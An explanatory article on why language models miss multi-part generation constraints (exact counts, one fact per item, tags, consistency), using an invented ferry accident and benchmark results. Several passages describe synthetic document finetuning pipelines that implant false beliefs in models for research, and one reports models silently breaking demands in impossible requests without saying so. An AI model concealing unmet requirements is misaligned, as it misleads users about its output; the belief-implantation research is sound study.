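# Why language models fail multi-part generation instructions: exact counts, one fact per item, required formats and consistency with supplied context

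## What a structured generation request asks for

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt by continuing the text. Often only the content of the reply matters, but in a structured generation request the user also specifies how many items the reply must have, which tags or fields must surround them, how much each item may contain, and what material the items must agree with. A constraint is a requirement that someone can check in the finished output. A request for twenty facts about an event, each in its own tag, has several constraints. Another program usually processes the output, so the output may be useless unless it meets all of them.

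Models often meet most of the constraints in such a request but miss one or two, partly because of how they produce text.

### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply, or the reply reaches a length limit.

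Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, a paper on training models to follow instructions, write the probabilities at step t as π(· | q, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>), where q is the instruction and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for all the tokens before position t. The probability of a whole reply of T tokens is then a product of single steps:

$$P(y \mid q) = \pi(y_1 \mid q)\cdot \pi(y_2 \mid q, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_T \mid q, y_{<T})$$

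Once the software has appended a token, that token is part of the input to every later step, and no step can delete or replace it. A model that has written a wrong date can add a correction later, but the output then contains both. Many current models first write out their reasoning, where they can draft a list and fix it, but they still can't delete or replace tokens in the reply that follows.

The length of a list is awkward to control because no single step sets it. After each item, the model assigns some probability to starting another and some to stopping, and the length depends on the results of these choices. The model's internal state may well include a plan for the list, but the plan takes effect only through these choices. If the reply ends after nineteen of twenty requested items, no later step can add the missing one.

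### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has written a 600-word description of an event that never happened. The ferry *Calder Rose* runs aground on a sandbank outside the harbour of Port Ansel on 14 March 2019, with 212 passengers aboard. A lifeboat crew from the village of Merrin evacuates them, and nobody dies. A retired judge, Ines Tolland, leads an inquiry, which traces the accident to a buoy that had drifted 300 metres from its charted position. The operator, Ansel Line, replaces the buoy in 2020. The rest of the description covers the weather, the ship's history and the hearings.

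The researcher pastes this into a prompt and adds an instruction: write exactly 20 facts about the event, put each in its own `<fact>` tag, state one fact per item, and contradict nothing in the description. The description is the supplied context. Here is an invented reply, with the middle left out:

```
<fact>The Calder Rose ran aground on 14 March 2019.</fact>
<fact>The ferry was carrying 212 passengers.</fact>
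<fact>Ines Tolland led the inquiry, which blamed a drifting buoy.</fact>
<fact>The lifeboat crew came from Merrin.
<fact>Nobody died in the accident.</fact>
   ... 13 more items, all correct ...
<fact>Ansel Line replaced the buoy in 2021.</fact>
```

The list has 19 items. The item about Ines Tolland states two facts (who led the inquiry and what it found), so it breaks the requirement of one fact per item, called atomicity. The Merrin item has no closing tag. The last item dates the new buoy to 2021 instead of 2020.

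Sixteen of the nineteen items have no errors, and a human reader would fix the rest in a minute or two, but a program would have more trouble. A simple extraction rule that takes everything between an opening tag and the next closing tag would merge the Merrin item with the one about nobody dying. It would return 18 items, one of them containing two facts and a stray tag. A strict parser would reject the whole list. A tally of "four errors" would therefore depend on which program parsed the list, because under the simple rule the missing tag also changes the count and creates a second non-atomic item.

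### Where such requests occur

Requests very close to this one are a routine step in synthetic document finetuning, a technique for changing what a model believes, where "believes" means only that the model behaves consistently as if a claim were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One language model writes thousands of documents that refer to a claim, and researchers then train a second model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Researchers use the technique to build test models with known false beliefs, and have tried using it to overwrite dangerous knowledge. The technique works fairly well. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that beliefs implanted this way often survived direct challenge and long reasoning, while models that had only read the claim in a prompt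 tended to abandon it under pressure. Claims that clash with basic knowledge of the world were fragile with both methods.

The pipeline begins with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the claim is true. Wang and colleagues give as an example "a detailed description of a fabricated event", and the ferry text is one. The pipeline then derives a list of key facts from the universe context. For each key fact, a model brainstorms types of document that might mention it, expands each type into more specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea, and revises them.

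The context is long because a bare claim leaves too much open. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity following an inverse cube law, which leaves unclear whether the year would have a different length. Several paragraphs of narrative can settle such questions in advance. But a long narrative doesn't suit the later steps, so a person or a model has to break it into facts. Slocum and colleagues met the same problem when they tested a rival technique that edits a model's weights directly and accepts only one short claim at a time. They converted each clause of the universe context into a single-sentence claim, then had a model rephrase every claim to fit a fixed template.

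*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) explicitly asks for atomic facts. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a universe context of five to eight paragraphs, "six to ten atomic key facts" and eighteen document types. Claude Sonnet 5 then writes the documents, varying their type, register, length and how openly they state the fact, with a target of 500 documents for each false claim. A range of six to ten is easier to satisfy than an exact number, but the bank holds 10,280 false claims. If the key-fact lists were wrong for 2% of them (an invented rate), about 200 lists would be faulty, too many to find by reading a sample.

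Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use exact counts in their prompts for *Illusions of Confidence?*, a study of how easily misleading context overturns a model's correct answers. One prompt for producing training data includes the line "Output exactly {n_pairs} blocks", where each block is a `<qa_pair>` tag containing a question and an answer. Another requires exactly n questions and n answers, all restating "ONE central proposition". A third, for writing documents, forbids contradicting the supplied answer. One appendix contains all four demands of the ferry example, but no single prompt includes them all.

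The list of facts comes early in the pipeline, and the later steps multiply whatever is in it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) drew 11 key facts from a universe context about a fictional AI company. They generated 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type (3,000 ideas per fact), and up to ten documents for each idea. The finished corpus had 164,470 documents, or roughly 15,000 per key fact on average.

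The effect of a bad item on those documents depends on the fault. A fact missing from the list gets no documents of its own. If an item contains two facts, the writing model may cover one and skip the other. Jose and Stastny (2026) give a real example in *Shallow Beliefs*, from a corpus of about 56,000 documents. Their key fact is a single sentence that covers a framework for thinking about AI, a 2031 monograph describing it, a fourth edition in 2034, the publisher, and the framework's central thesis. The sample document written from that sentence includes the monograph, the publisher, the thesis and "revised editions through 2034", but doesn't mention a fourth edition, so there is no clear yes or no answer to whether it states the key fact. This need not have harmed their model, but anyone who wanted to measure coverage fact by fact would have to split the sentence first.

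A contradiction is worse. Xu and colleagues' document-writing prompt requires the document to mention the given fact and be consistent with the universe details. If the fact puts the new buoy in 2021 and the details put it in 2020, no document can openly state the fact and satisfy both instructions. Some documents would say 2021 and others 2020, and the model would be trained on both.

Indirect evidence suggests that inconsistency of this kind matters. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step at the end of their pipeline substantially increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, which made some of its documents inconsistent. With the bug fixed, revision brought only "a more modest benefit", so much of its original effect apparently came from fixing inconsistencies in the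 drafts. The parallel with a faulty list of facts is loose, because the bug withheld the context, and I know of no controlled comparison between good and bad lists in these pipelines.

### Verifiable and semantic constraints

A short program can check two of the four constraints in the ferry request by counting the items and testing whether every opening tag has a closing one. Both are verifiable constraints, which a program can check without judging meaning. A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail for one such constraint.

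Atomicity and agreement with the description are semantic constraints, meaning that checking them requires understanding the text. At scale, this is usually done by a model judge, a second language model that grades the output. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two kinds of constraint "hard" and "soft". In their experiments, they check the hard constraints with written rules and the soft ones with the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

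Shortcuts that turn a semantic constraint into a verifiable one can give wrong results. To enforce one fact per item, a program could flag every item that contains the word "and". It would miss the Ines Tolland item, which joins its two facts with "which", and wrongly flag "The sandbank lies between the harbour and the lighthouse", which is a single fact. To check consistency with the description, a program could flag any year that does not occur there. It would catch 2021 but miss an item that puts the new buoy in 2019, because the description gives 2019 as the year of the accident.

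Verifiers are cheap and give the same result every time, whereas a model judge costs money and can itself be wrong. This is why IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, contains only verifiable constraints. The same considerations shape the filters in real pipelines. Donnelly and colleagues discard any reply that lacks a filled `<content>` block. Sutradhar and Roger drop documents that are shorter than 40 characters or contain strings that would reveal the text as synthetic. A well-formatted document with the wrong year would pass both filters. Before filtering, Sutradhar and Roger also run an editing pass to remove hedging and any allusion to the true version of events, but this requires reading the text and cannot be reduced to string matching.

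### Two pass rates

Once each constraint is marked pass or fail, there are two natural ways to score a batch of outputs, and they can make the same model look very different. For N outputs, let k<sub>i</sub> be the number of constraints on output i, and let c<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if output i passes constraint j and 0 if it fails.

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of all individual checks that pass:

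$$\text{per-constraint pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}}{\sum_{i} k_i}$$

The all-pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint at once:

$$\text{all-pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} c_{ij}$$

In the second formula, a single zero makes the whole product zero. Zhang and colleagues define both quantities for a single response and call them constraint-level and instruction-level accuracy.

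Three toy replies to the ferry request show the difference. Reply A has 19 items and is otherwise sound. Reply B is correct throughout. Reply C has 20 correctly tagged items, but one of them holds two facts and another has a changed date.

| Reply | Exactly 20 items | Tags closed | One fact per item | No contradiction | Checks passed | All passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 4 | no |
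| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 | yes |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 of 4 | no |

Nine of the twelve checks pass, so the per-constraint pass rate is 75%. One reply in three passes all its checks, so the all-pass rate is 33%.

The per-constraint rate and the all-pass rate do not determine each other. If all three failures were in reply A, the per-constraint rate would still be 75%, but the all-pass rate would rise to 67%. If each reply had one failure, the all-pass rate would be zero. The all-pass rate is the one that matters for a pipeline that can use only intact lists, and it tends to fall as a request gains constraints, since each new one is another chance to fail. The per-constraint rate is still useful for diagnosis because, broken down by constraint, it can show that a model closes its tags reliably but cannot count.

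The per-constraint rate also depends on how the checks are counted. In the table, "one fact per item" is a single check on the whole list. A scorer could instead check each of the twenty items separately, and do the same for contradictions. Reply C would then have 42 checks: one for the count, one for the tags, twenty for one fact per item and twenty for agreement with the description. It would pass 40 of them, raising its score from 50% to 95%, but it would still fail the all-pass measure.

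## How success falls as constraints are added

The ferry list has to pass 61 checks. Each of the twenty items must have its own closed tag, state a single fact and agree with the description, which makes 60 checks, and the list must also have the exact count. How reliable must a model be on each check for whole lists to usually pass?

The simplest estimate treats the checks as independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others. If each check passes with probability p, the probability that all k of them pass is

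$$P(\text{all } k \text{ pass}) = p^k$$

With k = 60 and p = 0.95, about 5% of lists pass. With p = 0.99, about 55% pass. For 90% of lists to pass, p has to be about 0.998, or one failure in roughly 570 checks.

When failures aren't independent, the pass rate for each constraint doesn't determine how often a reply meets all of them, as the three toy replies showed. If each list faces 60 checks and each check passes 99% of the time, anywhere from 40% to 99% of lists could be perfect, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same lists.

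### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports both pass rates for 15 models on a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt names a topic and adds between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn at random from 36 types. These types include exact word counts, forbidden letters, tables of a given size and sentences in alphabetical order. In one sample prompt, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

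Programs do all the scoring, so a model judge's errors can't affect the results. Another program rejects combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy, which removes about 32% of random draws at four constraints and about 98% at twelve. Word counts and forbidden letters come from the same ranges whether a prompt has one constraint or twelve, so individual constraints don't get stricter as more are added.

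Two fitted curves summarise the results. The per-constraint pass rate, averaged over the models, falls slowly:

$$\text{per-constraint pass rate}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers the average to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve on prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-pass rate falls much faster:

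$$\text{all-pass rate}(k) \approx e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

In these results, each added constraint reduced the share of outputs that passed every check by nearly a third. With eight constraints, the models passed 40.7% of individual checks, but only 5.7% of outputs passed all eight. With twelve, they passed 29.2% of individual checks, and 1.4% of outputs passed all twelve.

The models differ greatly, as Vasileva's figures for each one show:

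| Model | Checks passed, 1 constraint | Checks passed, 8 constraints | All-pass rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 66% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 30% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 50% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78% | 54% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 25% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 12% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 23% | 2 |
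| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 43% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64% | 46% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 43% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57% | 44% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 41% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 55% | 40% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 15% | 1 |

In the abstract, Vasileva gives the limit of reliable instruction following as "5–6 simultaneous constraints", where "reliable" means that at least half of the outputs pass. That limit applies only to the top two models. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

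The thresholds are low partly because many of the constraints are hard. With a single constraint, the models' combined pass rate was only 71%, and they rarely met some types, such as an exact number of characters, which is much harder than closing a tag. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones can probably handle more constraints. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary constraints a current model can handle.

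### Which constraints degrade fastest

Vasileva divides each constraint type's pass rate at k constraints by its pass rate when it is the only constraint, so that types of different difficulty can be compared. On this measure, structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, lost about 7% of their original pass rate with each added constraint. Lexical constraints, which require or forbid particular words and letters, lost just under 4%. Among individual types, the pass rate fell most steeply for a ban on using any word twice, followed closely by a requirement for integers that add up to a given total, and it hardly fell for a ban on one particular word.

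One explanation is that a model can break some constraints at any point in the output. It can meet a requirement to include a word by using it once, but it can break a ban on repeated words with every later word. Vasileva's verifiers also give partial credit, and outputs averaged 79% on the ban on repetition, although only 28% met it fully. Across the 36 constraint types, those with a wider gap between partial credit and full success tended to degrade faster (a correlation of −0.58). One fact per item and agreement with the supplied context are constraints of this kind, since any of the twenty items can break them.

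Bans on specific letters don't fit the explanation. Any word can break such a ban, yet the pass rate for these bans at eight or more constraints was still 95% of its original value. About 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response, so models tended to break the rule early or not at all.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures of different constraints are nearly independent, and that the all-pass rate therefore falls because the individual pass rates multiply. The evidence is a mean correlation coefficient (φ) of 0.067 across 601 pairs of constraint types, where 0 means one constraint's result gives no information about the other's and 1 means the two always pass or fail together. The few high values mostly came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, an exact sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the first letters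 of the sentences had a φ of 0.50, because a wrong number of sentences breaks both.

The pass rates are evidence that the checks are not close to independent. If eight checks each passed 40.7% of the time independently, all eight would pass together 0.08% of the time. The measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

Averaging over models of unequal ability explains part of the gap. Raising each model's own pass rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Weaker models lower the average pass rate but contribute few perfect outputs.

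Differences in difficulty between constraints do not raise the all-pass rate the way differences between models do. Suppose models always meet half of the constraint types and never meet the other half. The average pass rate p is 50%, and an output for a prompt with two randomly drawn types passes both checks about a quarter of the time, as p² predicts. If instead half of the models pass every check and half fail every check, the average is still 50%, but half of the outputs pass both. The results differ because all the checks on an output test the same model, while a prompt can mix easy and hard constraints. Unequal constraints could raise the all-pass rate only if easy ones tended to appear together, which the filter for impossible combinations may have caused to some extent.

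Individual models also passed every check more often than they would have if failures were independent. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its checks at six constraints, so independent failures would have let it pass all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. The same holds for Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints (33% predicted) and Gemini 3.1 Pro at three (37% predicted). Their failures must have clustered in the same responses, unless the filter made some prompts much easier than others.

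There are several obvious ways for one event to fail many checks at once:

- **Refusals.** GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. A refusal may happen to satisfy a ban on some word, but it contains no table, acrostic or three-paragraph essay.
- **Truncation.** A model that spends its whole token allowance on reasoning never reaches the answer. (A larger allowance substantially improved the results of some models.)
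- **Missing answer tags.** The prompts tell models to put the answer in a tag. When the tag is missing, the verifiers score the entire response, including any reasoning in it.

For example, if half of a model's outputs fail completely, and each of eight checks passes independently 80% of the time in the other half, the per-constraint rate is 40%, as in the benchmark. The all-pass rate is then 8.4%, compared with 0.07% if every check passed independently 40% of the time. This example is invented, and Vasileva's averages do not show how much each cause contributes, but two of the models illustrate the contrast. Over all prompts, Llama 3.1 405B passed 46% of checks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%, yet their all-pass rates were 12% and 39%. Llama almost never refused and always used the answer tag, so its failures were scattered over many outputs. Gemini used the tag in only 47% of its responses.

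The low average φ is consistent with this. Vasileva computes φ for each model and then takes the median, which reduces the influence of the minority of models that often fail many checks at once. Even a weak correlation adds up when every pair of checks shares it. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of shared difficulty, a correlation of 0.067 would raise the chance of passing all eight checks from 0.08% with no correlation to about 0.5%.

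Vasileva also compares the measured all-pass rates with the rates expected if constraints failed independently, but this comparison mixes the effect of longer prompts with the effect of clustered failures. With a single constraint, the two rates should match because there is no other constraint to correlate with, yet the measured rate is 26 points higher. The prediction must therefore use pass rates pooled over prompts of every size, which are much lower than the rates for single constraints.

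DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall per-constraint rate and overall all-pass rate are both 22.4%. Vasileva attributes the match to missing answer tags, but the two rates would differ here if every failed output had failed all its checks. This is because the all-pass rate gives every output the same weight, while the per-constraint rate gives more weight to outputs with more constraints. Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs with one constraint pass, and that 12 of 100 outputs with eight constraints pass completely while the other 88 fail every check. The all-pass rate is then 46%, but the per-constraint rate is only 20%. For DeepSeek's two rates to be equal, some of its failed outputs must have passed some of their checks.

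### Load and independence measured separately

The all-pass curve alone could wrongly suggest that constraints fail independently. The single-constraint pass rate of 70.7%, raised to the eighth power, is 6.2%, which is close to the measured 5.7%. But this calculation ignores both the fall in each constraint's pass rate as others are added and the clustering, and these two large errors roughly cancel.

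Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner test in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gives each one to ten compatible constraints, so the task stays the same while the number of constraints grows. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. With one constraint, GPT-4o passed 94% of the time. With ten, it passed 85% of the individual checks but met all ten constraints only 21% of the time. The best model, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, met all ten 78% of the time.

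Harada and colleagues then tried to predict the all-pass rate by multiplying the pass rates of the individual constraints. For ten constraints, the prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average when they used rates measured with each constraint alone, but by only 2 when they used rates measured with nine other constraints present. GPT-4o's averages show roughly the same pattern. Its average pass rate for a constraint alone was 0.94, which to the tenth power gives 54%, far above the actual 21%. Its average with nine others present was 0.85, which gives 20%.

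So on this benchmark, failures were close to independent once the measured pass rates included the effect of the added load. This needn't contradict the clustering in Vasileva's data. A model that passes 85% of its checks can have failed completely on at most 15% of its outputs, so few of them can have been refusals or missing answers. Multiplying pass rates seems to predict overall success when the failures are small errors scattered across outputs.

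Extrapolating from prompts with fewer constraints is risky, even with a fitted curve, so pipeline planners are better off measuring pass rates with the full set of constraints in the prompt. A logistic regression that used only the number of constraints was trained to predict how often all ten constraints would be met. Its predictions were within 3 points on average after training on prompts with up to nine constraints, but missed by 15 points after training on prompts with up to five.

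### Constraints that become fragile in combination

Some pass rates fall much further than the average. Harada and colleagues also built StyleMBPP, a set of Python programming tasks with up to six style rules, one of which limits every line to 79 characters. When this was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With the other five rules added, they met it 20% and 2% of the time. One of the other rules requires a licence notice, a long block of legal text, which may be part of the cause. GPT-4o was slightly behind both models with a single rule but far ahead with six. It met all six 68% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini and 1% for Claude.

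Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) looked for this pattern in tasks about short videos. Their benchmark, *VCIFBench*, has 306 satisfiable prompts and 40 types of constraint covering content, format, style and structure. Programs check some constraints and a model judge checks the rest. Across ten models, the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 57% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, although only twelve prompts had eight.

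Some types in VCIFBench were hard at any load. Models passed the requirement to summarise the video 22% of the time in prompts with at most three constraints and 30% in prompts with six or more. Others became fragile mainly in company:

| Constraint | At most 3 constraints | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of sentences | 90% | 70% |
| Required closing phrase | 88% | 60% |
| Output in CSV format | 80% | 61% |
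| Required output language | 88% | 74% |

Xu and colleagues read the failed outputs and found some plausible conflicts between constraints. In those outputs, models given both a length limit and a list of required details either exceeded the limit or left something out. Models asked to adopt a persona added greetings and introductions that broke a required opening. But the constraint types were not randomly assigned, and the rising pass rate for summaries suggests that the small and large prompts differed in other ways too.

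This is compatible with the low φ values behind Vasileva's finding that constraints rarely interfere with each other. φ measures whether two constraints fail in the same outputs, and interference can lower a pass rate without any such link. For example, if adding a persona lowers the pass rate for sentence counts from 90% to 70%, whether or not the persona itself succeeds, the interference is large but φ is zero. The low φ values do count against a strong trade-off, in which meeting one constraint usually means breaking the other, because that would make φ clearly negative and only one of the 601 pairs fell below −0.05. One could detect interference more generally by comparing a constraint's pass rate with and without a particular second constraint, keeping the total number of constraints the same.

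With enough constraints, a request may become impossible without the user noticing. The ferry request, for example, would be impossible if the description contained only fifteen distinct facts. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 video prompts in which each demand was reasonable but no answer could meet them all. The ten models pointed out the conflict in only 60 of 1,000 responses. In most of the responses that the team examined closely, the model met some demands and broke others without saying so. Vasileva's results with impossible prompts suggest that models are quite consistent in what they drop. When a prompt required certain words but banned a letter in them, models nearly always kept the words and broke the ban. A pipeline that relies on the model to report impossible requests will therefore usually get a faulty output.

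### Nested constraints

Most constraints in the benchmarks so far apply to the whole response. Real prompts often constrain parts of it. For example, a prompt may ask for JSON (a common text format for data with named fields) with a "headline" field of at most 60 characters and a "bullets" field of exactly three items. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 606 prompts that specify an output format, all from open-source applications, and found nested parts in 68% of them.

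Their benchmark has 600 prompts, with 150 at each of four nesting depths. At depth 0, all constraints apply to plain text. At depth 3, containers are nested three deep. A program finds each part of the output and checks its constraints. If the program can't find or parse a container, everything inside it also fails.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 49% | 43% | 35% |
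| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 42% | 28% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 38% | 14% | 6% |

The table gives all-pass rates for the best three of the seven models. The other four were at 10% or below from depth 1 onwards. For every model, the biggest drop came with the first level of nesting. Mao and Chen suggest that training data contains mostly flat lists of constraints, but they don't test this. Deeper prompts probably also contain more constraints, and because the results are grouped only by depth, they don't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of the number of constraints.

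Here the failures are dependent by design, and the results show the sign of dependence that was missing for DeepSeek. Gemini 3 Flash had an all-pass rate of 33% but a per-constraint rate of only 24%. When it failed, it often got an outer container wrong and so failed every constraint inside, and the largest prompts lost the most. With a strict parser, the unclosed tag in the ferry list has the same effect, so a small improvement in tagging may help more than a larger improvement in the facts.

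### Five constraints or thirty-seven rules

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) estimates that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, can hold 37 to 38 rules at once. The two studies count different things, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini can follow six times as many instructions as GPT-5.5.

Kutomanov's rules are as simple as possible. The model receives a meaningless stream of common nouns and a list of replacements such as "lake → stone", and must rewrite the stream with every replacement made. Each occurrence of a listed word is one trial, which a program marks right or wrong. Using 642,430 trials across 2,958 requests, Kutomanov fitted a statistical model of how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text and other kinds of load. The "instruction capacity" is the number of rules at which this chance falls to 95% when every other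 kind of load is at its lowest. The capacity falls to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needs replacing.

The capacity measures single replacements, while Vasileva's thresholds measure whole outputs. If 37 rules each applied once, and each replacement independently had a 95% chance of being right, 15% of the outputs would be free of errors. Vasileva's standard requires half the outputs to be free of errors, so GPT-4o mini would fail it at 37 rules.

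Applying Kutomanov's standard to Vasileva's data still doesn't reconcile their results. GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of its checks only with one or two constraints, and no other model did so even with one. The remaining difference comes from the tasks. Replacing "lake" with "stone" doesn't change what the other rules require, but in an essay all the constraints apply to the same words, so swapping one word to avoid a forbidden letter can break a character count or repeat a word used earlier. As Kutomanov points out, each new constraint makes the task itself harder, so a falling pass rate alone doesn't show that a model has reached a limit on how many instructions it can track.

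Measured success rates also depend on the kind of instruction and the standard of success, so the number of instructions means little by itself. Kutomanov cites IFScale, a benchmark that asks models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Kutomanov also cites a study by Eliav in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once a prompt had 80 rules.

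The ferry list falls between the essays and the word replacements. Most of its 60 checks are separable, since correcting the year in one item does not affect the tag on another. But the exact count depends on all the items, because splitting an item with two facts turns a list of twenty into twenty-one. For such a list, p^60 is a reasonable first estimate if p is measured on complete twenty-item lists. A pass rate measured on single facts would probably make the estimate too high.

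## Producing an exact number of items

The ferry request asks for exactly twenty facts, and the sample reply has nineteen. The obvious diagnosis is that the model can't count, but "counting" covers three separate tasks here:

- **Counting a finished list.** The items are all in the prompt, and the model reports how many there are.
- **Keeping a running count.** The model is partway through its own list and has to stop after item twenty, which means its internal state must somehow differ between item nineteen and item twenty.
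- **Planning the content.** The model has to find enough material for twenty items and divide it so that the list ends there.

Most experiments test models on finished lists, because these are easy to score. Writing twenty facts depends on keeping a running count and following a plan, so those experiments are only indirect evidence about the ferry list.

### What attention can count

Nearly all language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and use attention to carry information between positions. At each position, attention assigns weights to the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their vectors. Because the weights add up to 1, the average reflects the proportions of different tokens but not how many there are.

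Suppose a prompt contains one start marker followed by n identical items, and attention weights them all equally. The marker's share of the average is then 1/(n + 1), and later layers can compute n from that share. The share falls from 0.1000 to 0.0909 when the count goes from 9 to 10, but only from 0.0100 to 0.0099 when it goes from 99 to 100, a change about 90 times smaller. In general, the difference in share between neighbouring counts is roughly proportional to 1/n².

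*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses how a transformer could count the occurrences of one token in a sequence. If the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own dimension. Averaging the vectors then gives a histogram of the text, and a single layer can read exact counts from it. Real vocabularies are much too large for this. Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 152,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, so the token vectors overlap and the histogram becomes inexact.

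A model can instead attend only to the tokens that match. If x tokens match, each gets a weight of about 1/x, and the layers after attention must invert that fraction to recover x. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network width needed for this inversion grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model of fixed size therefore can't count exactly with this method once the text is long enough.

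Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit by a different argument in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compared a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears one extra time. They showed that if information about position fades with distance, the final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Models store these vectors at low precision, so at some length the two round to the same values, and the model must give both sequences the same answer.

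Both results describe how the problem grows, and both concern a single pass through the model with no partial counts written down, so neither rules out counting to twenty. They do apply to the closing tags in the ferry list. Although the facts all differ, each ends in the same tag, and counting those tags is close to the task that Yehudai and colleagues studied.

### Counting a list that is already there

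Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count reliably. They asked each model to count the identical items in strings of various lengths, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. A model's "counting capacity" is the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy typically stayed close to perfect until shortly before the limit and then collapsed. The limit also depended on trivial details such as the separator. One frontier model could count to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs.

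Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Their explanation is that a model can't match its notes to particular items when the items are identical. If it writes "30 so far", it can't find the thirtieth "a" again. Facts about a ferry differ from one another, so this obstacle mostly disappears, and twenty facts is well below the median capacity anyway.

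Older open models fail on much shorter lists of ordinary words. In September 2026, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues gave seven of these models the same 1,300 prompts in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. Each prompt contained a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items and asked for a single integer. The study used five kinds of items, including common English words and random strings of letters and digits.

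| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | slightly too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | a nearby even number |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number |
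| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers |

Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words and on only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. A gradual loss of resolution would make twelve items harder than eleven, so it can't explain this pattern. Nor does the way the tokenizer splits words. The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, and every model counted them more accurately. (They are also more distinctive, which may help.)

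### Is the right count inside the model?

Ait Hou and colleagues looked for the missing count with linear probes. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally, and the activations at one layer and position form a vector h. Researchers record h for many prompts whose correct count y they know, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to y. If the formula also gives the right count on prompts left out of the fitting, the activations contain the count in a simple form, whatever the model answered.

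When a model miscounted a list of common words, the probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled counts did so in about 7%. The models' wrong answers therefore seem to arise late, after the information needed for the right answer is available.

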